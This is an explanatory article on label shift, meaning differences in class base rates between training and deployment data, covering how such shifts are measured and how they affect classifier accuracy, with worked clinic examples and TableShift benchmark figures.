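# Label shift as a difference in base rates: how it is measured, and why studies of distribution shift often neglect it

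## What is label shift, and how does it differ from other kinds of distribution shift?

Label shift is a change in how common each class is between the data used to train a classifier and the data it is later applied to. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to a case, such as ill or healthy, or spam or not spam. It learns from labelled examples, and the standard methods assume that later cases come from the same distribution as those examples, but often they do not. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift or dataset shift, and label shift is one form of it. For a yes/no label, label shift is the difference between the percentage of "yes" cases in the training data and the percentage in the later data.

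In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic that trains a pneumonia detector in August on the past year's chest X-rays, in which 0.1% of patients have pneumonia. For several months the detector flags about 0.1% of new patients, and then in January it flags 5%. The detector hasn't changed, so the patients must be different. The clinic wants to know the true rate of pneumonia and whether the detector is still accurate. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the true rate is above 5%, since a detector trained when pneumonia was rare should tend to classify doubtful X-rays as healthy.

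Large gaps in base rates also occur in practice. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* covers one product at four medical centres. Atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was present in 5 of 299 patients (1.7%) at one centre and 69 of 250 (27.6%) at another.

### Base rates and the joint distribution

A domain is a population or setting that supplies data, such as one hospital, one region or one year. The source domain (S) supplies the training data, and the target domain (T) is where people test or use the model. The base rate π is the share of positive cases in a domain, which doctors call prevalence. The base-rate difference is Δ = π_T − π_S. If the true January rate in the pneumonia story were 5%, Δ would be 4.9 percentage points.

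A base rate leaves out what the cases look like. For that one needs the joint distribution p(x,y), which gives the probability of each combination of features x (an X-ray, a list of symptoms, the entries on a form) and label y. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distributions of the training and test data. A joint distribution always splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

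p(x,y) = p(y) · p(x|y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

The factor p(x|y) is the distribution of features within a class, for example how often ill people cough. The factor p(y|x) is the distribution of classes given the features, for example how often people who cough are ill.

In an invented example, a source clinic has 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill, and the only feature is whether a patient has a cough. Eighty of the ill patients cough, as do 90 of the 900 healthy ones. The chance that a random patient is both ill and coughing is 8%. We can calculate this from the label, as the 10% of patients who are ill times the 80% of ill patients who cough, or from the feature, as the 17% of patients who cough times the 47% of coughing patients who are ill.

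### Pure label shift, covariate shift and concept shift

Researchers name each kind of shift after the factor that changes. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) describes each kind as replacing one factor in the joint distribution. In pure label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. In covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for a feature), p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, and under the strict definition p(x) does not.

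The table compares the source clinic with three invented target clinics, one for each kind of shift.

| | Source clinic | Pure label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who are ill (π) | 10% | 40% | 25% | 15% |
| Share of patients who cough | 17% | 38% | 50% | 17% |
| Share of the ill who cough | 80% | 80% | 95% | 87% |
| Share of the healthy who cough | 10% | 10% | 35% | 5% |
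| Share of coughers who are ill | 47% | 84% | 47% | 76% |
| Share of non-coughers who are ill | 2% | 13% | 2% | 2% |

In the label-shift clinic, an outbreak has raised the proportion of patients who are ill, p(y). Ill and healthy patients each cough as often as they did before, so p(x|y) is unchanged. But p(x) and p(y|x) both change, because coughs are more common and a cough is a stronger sign of illness. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that p(x) may change under label shift along with p(y).

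Bayes' theorem determines how much p(y|x) changes. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the formula. Each old probability p_S(y|x) is multiplied by the ratio of the new base rate to the old one for that label, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. For a patient who coughs, this gives 0.47 × (0.40/0.10) = 1.88 for "ill" and 0.53 × (0.60/0.90) = 0.35 for "healthy". After rescaling, the chance of illness is 84%, as in the table. So a change in base rates with p(x|y) fixed must alter p(y|x), except where the features already identify the class with certainty.

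The covariate-shift clinic specialises in coughs, so half of its patients have one, but a patient with a cough is as likely to be ill as at the source clinic. The base rate still rises from 10% to 25% because the clinic sees more people with the symptom. The concept-shift clinic sees the same people as the source clinic, but its doctors define the illness more broadly and count 50 more of the patients with coughs as ill. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of newspapers in two cities. They may run the same stories, but which ones count as local news depends on the city.

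The term "label shift" has a loose sense and a pure one, and mixing them up causes trouble. In the loose sense, it means any difference in base rates between domains. The base rate rose at all three target clinics, so they all have label shift in this sense, but only the outbreak clinic has it in the pure sense.

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, use the loose sense. For their benchmark of 15 yes/no prediction tasks on tabular data, they score label shift from the base rates alone, as the square of Δ. They acknowledge in a footnote that this is a "slight abuse of the terminology", since the term usually means that only p(y) changes, but they use it because almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three kinds. Eleven years earlier, Moreno-Torres and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite view. They considered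 shifts in which both factors change to be rarer than the others and impossible to solve.

Hospitals with different disease rates tend to differ in other ways too. One example is the RARE25 challenge, a competition to detect early cancer of the oesophagus in endoscopy images. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report that 158 of the 3,095 public training images, or about 5%, showed neoplasia (abnormal, possibly cancerous growth). For scoring, the organisers resampled the hidden test images to one positive for every 100 negatives. Resampling alone produces pure label shift, because it changes the class proportions without changing the images themselves. But the training images came from two Dutch centres and the hidden test images from twelve centres, and some training images had compression artefacts that the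 test images lacked. Both the base rate and p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, therefore differed between training and test.

Cause and effect offer some guide to which shift to expect. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so an outbreak can raise p(y) without altering p(x|y). Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the label-shift definition for problems in which the label causes the features, and covariate shift for problems in which the features determine the label, with credit card fraud as their example. This seems too strict, because pure label shift can also come from how researchers collect data. In a case-control study, the example Saerens and colleagues use, researchers recruit equal numbers of ill and healthy people whatever the true rate of illness. They select people by label and not by features, so p(x|y) carries over to the real population but p(y)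 does not.

### Measures of a classifier, and which of them depend on the base rate

Suppose the source clinic's classifier simply flags everyone who coughs. A confusion matrix counts its hits and misses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The true-positive rate (TPR, or sensitivity) is the share of ill patients that the classifier flags, here 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy patients that it flags, here 10%. The true-negative rate (TNR, or specificity) is 1 − FPR, here 90%. Accuracy is the share of all patients that the classifier gets right, (80 + 810)/1,000 = 89%. It is an average of the TPR and the TNR in which the base rate sets the weights:

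accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π) · TNR

At the outbreak clinic the TPR and TNR are the same, but 40% of patients are ill, so accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 86%. A majority-class classifier, which gives every case the more common label, would be 90% accurate at the source clinic and 60% accurate at the outbreak clinic. At the source clinic it would be more accurate than the cough rule without detecting any ill patients. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate because it weights the TPR and TNR equally. For the cough rule, it is 85% at both clinics.

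*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) explains why the TPR and TNR stay the same under label shift. Sensitivity (TPR) depends only on the positive cases and specificity (TNR) only on the negative cases, so a change in the ratio of positives to negatives affects neither. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, states the general rule that if p(x|y) is the same in two domains, then so is the distribution, within each class, of any fixed function of x, including a classifier's scores. The AUROC is therefore also stable, since it is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, 2024).

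A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 47% of the cases it gives a 47% chance of illness are ill. Pure label shift breaks calibration even though it leaves the AUROC unchanged. A model trained at the source clinic would still give coughers a 47% chance of illness at the outbreak clinic, where 84% of them are ill.

This stability depends on p(x|y) staying fixed. In the covariate-shift clinic, where p(x|y) changes, the same cough rule has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 35%. In real patients, the chest X-ray software's specificity for atelectasis ranged from 81% to 100% across the four centres, and its sensitivity from 56% to 68%, all at the same default threshold. Under pure label shift, both should vary only by chance. The study reports these differences as descriptive because some centres had very few positive cases, so the differences in sensitivity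 could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences in specificity, which was estimated from between 61 and 294 negative patients per centre, so something besides the base rate probably differed between the centres.

### Test settings

Researchers call test data from the source domain in-distribution (ID) and test data from the target domain out-of-distribution (OOD). Gardner and colleagues define the shift gap as OOD accuracy minus ID accuracy for the same model, on cases the model did not see in training. For the cough rule, moving to the outbreak clinic gives a gap of 86% − 89% = −3 points. One of their real tasks is to predict whether a hospital will readmit a diabetic patient within 30 days, with the patient's admission source as the domain. A well-tuned standard model had a gap of about −6 points on this task.

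Two lines of research differ in what data the developer has from the target. In domain generalisation the developer has no target data and trains on several source domains in the hope that the model will also work on the target. Ten of the 15 TableShift tasks have the two or more training domains that such methods need. In domain adaptation the developer also has unlabelled target cases. The pneumonia clinic is in this position in January, with plenty of new X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses.

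### Names and history

Researchers studied label shift before it had that name. Lipton and colleagues trace a forerunner of their own method to epidemiologists writing in 1966, and a related sampling problem to econometrics in 1977. In 2002, Saerens and colleagues worked on label shift without calling it a shift, writing instead of "new a priori probabilities", meaning new base rates for the classes.

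Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues popularized the vocabulary of shifts in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009). In the opening chapter, Amos Storkey describes six cases, including simple covariate shift and prior probability shift, his name for pure label shift. The book's part on algorithms covers only covariate shift. Three years later, Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terms. They found six names for dataset shift as a whole and contradictory definitions of covariate shift. Most authors held p(y|x) fixed, while one pair required it to change. Moreo credits the name "label shift" to the 2018 paper by Lipton and colleagues, who also mention "target shift" as a synonym. "Class-prior change" is another.

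Medical researchers often write "prevalence shift", which has the same double meaning as "label shift". *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) uses it loosely, for a discrepancy between class frequencies in development and in deployment. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses it in the pure sense, with p(x|y) unchanged. Even specialists disagree over some cases. Moreo describes a calibration method for classifiers that are trained on balanced classes and then applied to very unbalanced ones. Its inventors classified the problem as covariate shift, but Moreo argues that it is label shift because only the base rates of the classes have changed.

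## How is label shift measured as a difference in base rates?

Measuring label shift for a yes/no label requires the base rates of the source and target domains. With labelled cases from both, one can calculate the proportion of positives in each and subtract. Researchers summarise the two base rates as a difference, a squared difference, a ratio or a divergence, and these measures can rank the same shifts in different orders. The base rates are also usually estimates, so they are subject to errors in the samples and labels.

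### TableShift's measure and its base rates

The TableShift benchmark is a good set of examples because Gardner and colleagues publish the source and target base rates for all 15 of its tasks. The data come from American surveys, hospital records, credit files and education records. The smallest task, Voting, has 8,280 rows, and the largest, Public Health Insurance, has 5.9 million. The source and target domains differ by task. In Voting, for example, the target is the South and the source is the rest of the United States.

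Gardner and colleagues keep back a test set from each domain and define label shift by their Equation 3:

Δ_y = ‖ȳ_train − ȳ_test‖²

Here ȳ is the mean label in a domain's test set, and "train" and "test" stand for the source and target domains. If positive cases are labeled 1 and negative cases 0, the mean label is the base rate, so Δ_y is (π_T − π_S)², or Δ². Gardner and colleagues call this the L2 difference in the base rates. That name usually means the unsquared distance, but their published values are squared.

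The table lists the published base rates, starting with the largest difference. The last three columns are calculated from these rates, and the final one gives the factor by which the odds of a positive case (positives divided by negatives) change from source to target. ICU stands for intensive care unit.

| Task (positive case) | Target domain | π_S | π_T | Δ | Δ² | Odds change by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
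| Public Health Insurance (has public cover) | People with disabilities | 0.224 | 0.636 | +0.412 | 0.1697 | 6.1 |
| FICO HELOC (falls 90 days behind on a home-equity credit line) | Applicants with an outside risk estimate below 63 | 0.255 | 0.569 | +0.314 | 0.0986 | 3.9 |
| ASSISTments (student's next answer is correct) | Ten schools absent from training | 0.695 | 0.437 | −0.258 | 0.0666 | 0.34 |
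| College Scorecard (college has a low completion rate) | Selected types of institution | 0.127 | 0.311 | +0.184 | 0.0339 | 3.1 |
| Hypertension (has the diagnosis) | Overweight or obese people | 0.402 | 0.584 | +0.182 | 0.0331 | 2.1 |
| Hospital Readmission (diabetic patient returns) | Patients admitted through the emergency room | 0.416 | 0.494 | +0.078 | 0.0061 | 1.4 |
| Income (at least $56,000) | New England | 0.321 | 0.398 | +0.077 | 0.0059 | 1.4 |
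| Sepsis (onset within six hours) | Patients more than 47 hours into an ICU stay | 0.012 | 0.075 | +0.063 | 0.0040 | 6.7 |
| ICU Length of Stay (over three days) | Medicare patients | 0.398 | 0.456 | +0.058 | 0.0034 | 1.3 |
| Childhood Lead (high lead level in blood) | Low-income households | 0.029 | 0.080 | +0.051 | 0.0026 | 2.9 |
| Voting (voted for president) | The South | 0.804 | 0.754 | −0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.75 |
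| Diabetes (has the diagnosis) | Everyone except non-Hispanic white people | 0.127 | 0.174 | +0.047 | 0.0022 | 1.4 |
| ICU Hospital Mortality (dies in hospital) | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 0.085 | 0.124 | +0.039 | 0.0015 | 1.5 |
| Food Stamps (receives them) | East South Central states | 0.191 | 0.220 | +0.029 | 0.0008 | 1.2 |
| Unemployment (is unemployed) | People without a high-school education | 0.034 | 0.052 | +0.018 | 0.0003 | 1.6 |

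Gardner and colleagues appear to have swapped two values in their list of Δ_y. They give 0.0332 for Diabetes and 0.0022 for Hypertension, but their base rates imply 0.0022 for Diabetes and 0.0331 for Hypertension. Their accuracy results support the base rates. Several models score exactly 82.6% on the Diabetes target, the accuracy of a classifier that answers "no" for everyone when 17.4% of people have the diagnosis.

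Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks on which well-tuned standard models lost accuracy in the target domain, so these 15 shifts are not a random sample of real ones. Where several splits were plausible, they chose the one with the largest drop in accuracy. For Sepsis, they tried splitting by hospital, found no drop, and split by length of stay instead. This selection may explain why the target's base rate is closer to 50% than the source's in all 15 tasks in the table, since a domain with a more even mix of labels is usually harder to predict accurately.

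The choice of domains can also build in a large difference. The home-equity task separates its domains by an outside company's estimate of credit risk. That estimate is a forecast of who will fall behind on payments, so the two groups were bound to have very different base rates.

### The absolute difference and its square

The size of Δ without its sign, |Δ|, is a standard quantity in probability theory. Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome and halving the sum. With two outcomes, this gives

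½ ( |π_T − π_S| + |(1 − π_T) − (1 − π_S)| ) = |Δ|

because any share that the positives gain, the negatives lose. The formula also works for any number of classes, so it extends the base-rate difference to labels with more than two values.

Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, use total variation distance to describe how data change over time. When they apply it to the labels alone, they call the result class drift. In one of their datasets, the label is whether an airline flight arrived on time. Between successive weeks, features such as airports and flight lengths hardly changed at first and changed a lot later, while the share of flights on time changed substantially at first and almost not at all later. In this dataset, a change in the features would have been a poor guide to a change in the base rate.

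Webb and colleagues prefer symmetric measures, for which the distance from one period to another is the same in both directions. An earlier paper, *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015), adds that the distance from A to C should not exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. The absolute difference |Δ| meets both conditions. Its square is symmetric but fails the second condition. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have base rates of 20%, 40% and 60%. The squared difference is 0.04 between A and B and 0.04 between B and C, but 0.16 between A and C, which is twice the sum of the other two.

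Squaring also shrinks small shifts much more than large ones. The base-rate difference in Public Health Insurance is 23 times that in Unemployment, but its Δ_y is more than 500 times as large. The five largest shifts in TableShift make up 73% of the sum of |Δ| but 93% of the sum of Δ², so any correlation with Δ_y across the benchmark depends heavily on those five tasks. A Δ_y of 0.006 may also look negligible, though it represents a difference of nearly 8 percentage points. Taking the square root recovers the size of the difference but not its direction, so Δ_y does not show that the base rate fell in ASSISTments and Voting and rose everywhere else.

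The squared difference is smooth at zero, which suits optimisation, and its sampling bias is easy to correct. But the signed difference Δ is clearer for describing a shift to a reader.

Research on quantification, the task of estimating class proportions in a set of unlabelled cases, uses similar measures to score how far an estimated proportion is from the true one. The same formulas can compare a target with a source. *Evaluation Measures for Quantification* (Sebastiani, 2018) defines absolute error as the absolute difference averaged over the classes, which for two classes is again |Δ|. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (2021) sums the absolute differences without dividing by the number of classes, which gives 2|Δ|. Two papers may therefore report "absolute errors" that differ by a factor of two for the same pair of base rates.

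Sebastiani also points out that the largest possible absolute error depends on the true proportions. If the source base rate is 50%, the target rate can differ from it by at most 50 points, but if the source rate is 1%, the target rate can differ by up to 99 points. Dividing |Δ| by its maximum puts every task on a scale from 0 to 1, but the result is harder to read because it is no longer in percentage points.

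### Ratios and odds

The same difference in base rates can matter much more for a rare class than for a common one. Sebastiani gives the example of estimating causes of death, where one estimate puts a cause at 1.01% of deaths when the truth is 0.01%, and another puts a cause at 11% when the truth is 10%. Both are off by one percentage point, but the first error is much worse because it could suggest an epidemic that does not exist. In another of his examples, an airline estimates the share of passengers who will not turn up, so that it can sell extra seats. Underestimating by five points leaves the same number of seats empty whether the true share is 10% or 20%, so the absolute difference is the right measure. Sebastiani concludes that the choice of measure depends on the application, and that no existing measure has all the properties he considers desirable.

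TableShift contains a similar contrast. Δ is larger for Hospital Readmission (7.8 points) than for Sepsis (6.3 points). But from source to target, positive cases become only 1.2 times as common in Readmission and more than six times as common in Sepsis. The odds rise 1.4-fold for Readmission and 6.7-fold for Sepsis. Sepsis has the eighth-largest shift in the benchmark by |Δ| and the largest by change in odds, just ahead of Public Health Insurance.

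Under pure label shift, the change in base-rate odds shows how far off the predicted probabilities are. The correction formula of Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker multiplies the odds of every prediction by this change. If the Sepsis shift were pure, a record that a well-calibrated source model gives a 10% chance of sepsis would have about a 43% chance in the target. For Readmission, 10% would become only 13%. Δ is more useful for accuracy, which changes in proportion to Δ under pure label shift because the TPR and TNR stay fixed.

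A ratio of base rates is easier to explain than a ratio of odds, but it depends on which class counts as positive. In the Voting task, the share of voters in the South is 0.94 times the share elsewhere, which seems like a minor difference, but the share of non-voters is 1.26 times as large. Swapping the classes only inverts the odds ratio. The odds of voting in the South are 0.75 times the odds elsewhere, and the odds of not voting are 1.34 times as high.

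Ratios and odds both fail when the source sample contains no positive cases, because the source base rate is then zero. *QuaPy* (2021), which describes a software library for quantification, gives the usual remedy, which is to add a small amount to every proportion, traditionally 1/(2T) for a sample of T cases, and rescale. The corrected ratio is finite but largely arbitrary, because it depends on the sample size. If the target base rate is 5%, the corrected ratio is 21 for a source sample of 200 cases without positives and 201 for one of 2,000 cases, also without positives, although the difference in base rates is 5 points in both cases.

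### KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is another measure that gives more weight to changes in rare classes. It is the average, over cases from one distribution, of the logarithm of how much more probable each outcome is under that distribution than under another. For two base rates it is

KL = π_T ln(π_T/π_S) + (1 − π_T) ln((1 − π_T)/(1 − π_S))

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. For small shifts it is roughly Δ² divided by 2π_S(1 − π_S). It therefore behaves like TableShift's measure with an adjustment for rarity: the same small Δ counts about 25 times as much at a base rate of 1% as at 50%. The KL divergence is 0.077 nats for Sepsis and 0.012 for Readmission, so it ranks them as the odds do.

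Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use KL divergence to set the size of simulated label shifts in *TAFFY*, a model for tabular data that learns from many artificial prediction tasks. To make some of these tasks more varied, they resample the rows of an artificial table according to their labels, which produces pure label shift. They adjust the resampling until the KL divergence from the original table reaches 0.1 nats. This moves an even split of labels to about 72% and 28%. The same 0.1 nats would move a base rate of 1.2% to only about 8.7%.

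Li and colleagues describe 0.1 nats as a mild shift, but only four of the 15 TableShift tasks exceed it: Public Health Insurance, FICO HELOC, ASSISTments and College Scorecard. TAFFY's simulated label shifts are therefore fairly strong compared with those in TableShift, which already favours large shifts.

Unlike Δ, KL divergence applies to any distribution, so it can also measure changes in the features. This helps Li and colleagues, who simulate covariate shift and changes in p(x|y) as well as label shift and want all three to be of similar strength. When a shift alters only one factor of the joint distribution, the KL divergence of the joint distribution equals that of the altered factor. Li and colleagues can therefore set the same 0.1 nats for every kind of shift.

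KL divergence has drawbacks as a description of a single pair of base rates. It is not symmetric, so for Sepsis it is 0.077 nats when the target is measured against the source and 0.043 nats the other way round. It also differs between rises and falls of the same size. From a base rate of 10%, a fall to 5% gives 0.017 nats and a rise to 15% gives 0.012. Like the ratio, it is undefined or unstable when a base rate is at or near 0 or 1.

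*LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021) specifies only two measures, both simpler, for a 2022 competition in quantification. These are absolute error and relative absolute error, which divides each class's difference by its true proportion. The paper cites a theoretical study that found these two the most satisfactory. The simplest way to report label shift is to publish the two base rates, as Gardner and colleagues do, because a reader can calculate every other measure from them.

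### Sampling error

The base rate in a sample differs from the base rate in the domain by chance. If the cases are independent, the standard error of the estimated Δ depends on both sample sizes, n_S and n_T:

SE(Δ) = √( π_S(1 − π_S)/n_S + π_T(1 − π_T)/n_T )

In the Voting task, the source test set has 520 respondents, of whom 80.4% voted, and the target test set has 2,772, of whom 75.4% voted. The estimated variances of these two rates are 0.000303 and 0.000067, so the standard error of their difference, Δ, is 0.019. An approximate 95% confidence interval, Δ ± 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.088 to −0.012. Turnout in the South, the target, was probably lower by about 1 to 9 percentage points.

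Four-fifths of that uncertainty comes from the small source test set. The source domain has 5,199 labelled respondents, counting the training and validation data, and the target has 3,081. If the split within each domain is random, using all of them halves the standard error to just under 0.010. A large target test set does not help much when the source test set is small. The home-equity task has 6,914 target cases but only 278 source cases, and its standard error is 0.027, though this is small relative to its Δ of 0.314.

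The TableShift paper's table of base rates labels one column as the variance of the sample proportion, but the values match standard errors, which are the square roots of variances. For the Voting source, the column shows 0.017, while the variance is 0.0003, whose square root is 0.017. A reader who treated the listed values as variances would calculate a standard error of 0.16 for Δ and conclude that the Voting shift was just noise.

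The usual interval is unreliable when a sample contains few positive cases. At the chest X-ray centre where 5 of 299 patients had atelectasis, it puts the base rate between 0.2% and 3.1%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities, runs from about 0.5% to 3.9%. Gardner and colleagues use this interval for their accuracy figures.

Squaring adds a bias. Chance errors in Δ are as often positive as negative, so they cancel out on average, but their squares are never negative and do not cancel. The expected value of the squared estimate is

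E[Δ̂²] = Δ² + SE(Δ)²

where Δ̂ is the estimate from the samples. For Voting the squared estimate is 0.0025 and the squared standard error is 0.00037, so the bias is about 15% of the measured Δ_y. This is the largest proportion in the benchmark. It is about 7% for ICU Length of Stay, 6% for ICU Hospital Mortality and about 1% or less elsewhere.

The bias matters most in small studies of small shifts. If two domains both have a base rate of 50% and a researcher labels 500 cases from each, the squared difference will average 0.001, which is more than the published Δ_y for Food Stamps or Unemployment. Subtracting the estimated squared standard error from Δ̂² corrects the bias. The result can be negative, which means that the data show no detectable shift. The absolute difference |Δ̂| is also biased upward when the true shift is close to zero, because chance alone will make the two samples differ,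 but the signed difference is unbiased.

Sampling error in Δ matters when the claim is about a wider population, such as voters in the South. Explaining why a model scored lower on these 2,772 southern respondents than on those 520 others requires the base rates of the two test sets, which are known exactly.

### Clustered data

The formula for the standard error assumes that each row is an independent draw from its domain. Rows often come in groups, such as many answers from one school or many measurements of one patient, and the rows in a group resemble each other, so the effective sample size is smaller than the number of rows. A standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of rows per group and ρ is the correlation between the labels of two rows in the same group.

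The ASSISTments target test set has 1,906 answers, but they come from only ten schools, or about 190 answers per school. The simple formula gives a standard error of about 0.011. If ρ were as low as 0.05, the variance would be about ten times as large and the standard error about 0.037, so the 95% interval around the 26-point drop would widen from about 2 points either way to about 7. The drop would still be large, but a few weak schools could account for much of it, and another ten schools might show a very different base rate.

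Grouping can also change what the base rate means. The Sepsis task has 1.55 million rows, each an hourly record of a patient in intensive care. Its source base rate of 1.2% is the share of hours in which sepsis was about to begin, not the share of patients who developed it. Patients who stay longer contribute more rows, so they have more weight in the base rate. A hospital that wants to know how many of its patients will develop sepsis needs to count patients, which may make the difference between two domains larger or smaller.

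### Errors in the labels

More data reduces sampling error but does not correct wrong labels. Suppose the labelling process correctly marks a share s of the true positives and wrongly marks a share f of the true negatives, and that both shares are the same in the two domains. The observed difference in base rates is then (s − f) × Δ. Since s − f is less than 1 whenever there are labelling errors, these errors make the shift look smaller than it is.

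The effect of labeling errors on the ratio depends on the kind of error. Missed positives reduce both base rates by the same proportion, so the ratio stays correct while the difference shrinks. For a rare class, false positives distort the ratio but barely change the difference. If the true base rates are 1% and 5% and the labels wrongly mark 1% of the negatives as positive, the observed rates are about 2% and 6%. The difference is still close to 4 points, but the ratio falls from 5 to about 3.

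Error rates that differ between domains are a more serious problem, because they can create a shift or hide one. In the Diabetes task, a positive case is someone who said in a telephone survey that they had ever been told they have diabetes, so people with undiagnosed diabetes count as negative. The observed rates are 12.7% among non-Hispanic white respondents and 17.4% among everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors had diagnosed 80% of cases in the first group and 70% in the second. The true rates would then be about 16% and 25%, a difference of 9 points instead of the observed 4.7. The survey answers are enough if Δ is meant to describe the labels on which a model is scored, but if it is meant to describe the disease, someone has to check the labels against a better test in both domains.

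### Changes in the definition of a label

When a label comes from thresholding a number, its base rate depends on the threshold. The Income task labels people positive if they earn at least $56,000, which gives base rates of 32.1% in the source and 39.8% in New England. A threshold of $20,000 or $200,000 would give different base rates and a different Δ for the same people. The same is true of labels based on blood lead levels or lengths of stay.

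The College Scorecard task shows how hard it can be to work out what a published base rate measures. Its label marks colleges with a low completion rate, and Gardner and colleagues set the cut-off at 50%, which they describe as close to the median for the institutions in the data. About half of the colleges should then be positive, but the base rates are 12.7% in the source and 31.1% in the target. One possible explanation is that colleges with no recorded completion rate count as negative, though the task description does not mention this. If so, part of the 18-point difference could reflect which types of college report their figures.

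Different domains may also define their labels differently. Liu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, trained a classifier on patients whose tumours had been sorted into six types, then tested it on other groups labelled under a standard with only five. The missing type, claudin-low, made up 9.5% of the training cases and 0% of the test cases. Comparing these base rates gives a label shift of 9.5 percentage points, but the difference comes from the labelling standard and does not show how common such tumours were among the patients.

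Liu and colleagues separated the two effects by restricting the classifier to the five permitted types and then adjusting for the remaining differences in base rates. In a test group of 987 patients, the restriction raised accuracy from 73.8% to 79.7%, and the base-rate adjustment added less than one percentage point. In a smaller group of 266, the two steps added 5.3 and 5.6 points. The restriction therefore accounted for most of the total gain in the larger group and about half in the smaller one.

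Cases of one class can also be recorded as a neighbouring class. Liu and colleagues call this the most common form of disagreement between groups of patients, and give the example of Luminal B tumours recorded as Luminal A in one group. In their training data, 35.7% of tumours were Luminal A and 23.9% Luminal B. A hospital with exactly the same patients that recorded both types as Luminal A would report a base rate of 59.6% for Luminal A, an apparent shift of 24 points. In their tests, they could not tell from unlabelled predictions which class was missing, so they recommend taking the list of permitted classes from each group's documentation before making any comparison.

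## How much of a model's loss of accuracy does a base-rate difference explain?

The base rate sets the weights of the TPR and TNR in a model's accuracy, so a change in the base rate can change the accuracy even when the TPR and TNR stay the same. Under pure label shift, a short formula gives the size of this change. The formula also gives an upper bound on how much accuracy a model can lose from a base-rate difference, and one can use that bound to check TableShift's published results task by task.

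### The shift gap under pure label shift

Under pure label shift a model has the same TPR and TNR in both domains, apart from chance. Its accuracy is π_S · TPR + (1 − π_S) · TNR in the source and π_T · TPR + (1 − π_T) · TNR in the target. Subtracting the first from the second gives

shift gap = Δ × (TPR − TNR)

For the cough rule at the outbreak clinic, Δ is 30 percentage points and TPR − TNR is 80% − 90% = −10 points, so the accuracy gap is 0.30 × (−10) = −3 points.

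Accuracy falls when the target has a larger share of the class that the model handles worse, and rises when it has a smaller share. For example, the cough rule's accuracy would rise from 86% to 89% if it moved from the outbreak clinic to the source clinic. A model with equal TPR and TNR has no accuracy gap, however large Δ is.

TPR and TNR both lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1, and the accuracy gap is at most |Δ|. If the base rate rises by 5 points, pure label shift lowers accuracy by at most 5 points. A model loses the full |Δ| only if it gets every case of one class right and every case of the other wrong, as a majority-class classifier does.

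The limit is lower for a model that is accurate in the source domain. If its error rate there is e and the rarer class makes up a share m of cases, its error rate within either class is at most e/m, which it reaches when all its errors fall on the rarer class. Its TPR and TNR therefore differ by at most e/m, and the loss is at most |Δ| × e/m. For example, if a model is 98% accurate in a source domain where 10% of cases are positive, e/m is 0.2, and a 30-point rise in the base rate could lower its accuracy by at most 6 points.

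In real shifts the TPR and TNR usually change as well. The gap then has three parts:

shift gap = Δ × (TPR_S − TNR_S) + π_T × (TPR_T − TPR_S) + (1 − π_T) × (TNR_T − TNR_S)

The first part is the change in accuracy the model would have had if only the base rate had changed. At the invented covariate-shift clinic, the base rate rises from 10% to 25%, the cough rule's TPR rises from 80% to 95%, and its TNR falls from 90% to 65%. These changes contribute −1.5, +3.75 and −18.75 points respectively, so accuracy falls by 16.5 points. That fall is larger than the 15-point difference in base rates, which alone rules out pure label shift.

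Multiplying Δ by the target's TPR and TNR instead of the source's gives a base-rate part of +4.5 points at the same clinic, and the other parts change to match. The source's rates are better for estimating how a change in the base rate alone would affect an existing model.

### Which metrics change with the base rate

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, sort 22 metrics by whether they change when only the base rate changes. Their worked example happens to have the same counts as the cough rule at the source clinic. When they lowered the base rate from 10% to 1% and held the TPR and TNR fixed, 11 metrics stayed the same and 11 changed. The table shows some metrics of each kind for the cough rule, with the outbreak clinic as the target.

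| Metric | Source clinic (10% ill) | Outbreak clinic (40% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 80% | 80% |
| FPR | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| AUROC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 86% |
| Precision (share of flagged patients who are ill) | 47% | 84% |
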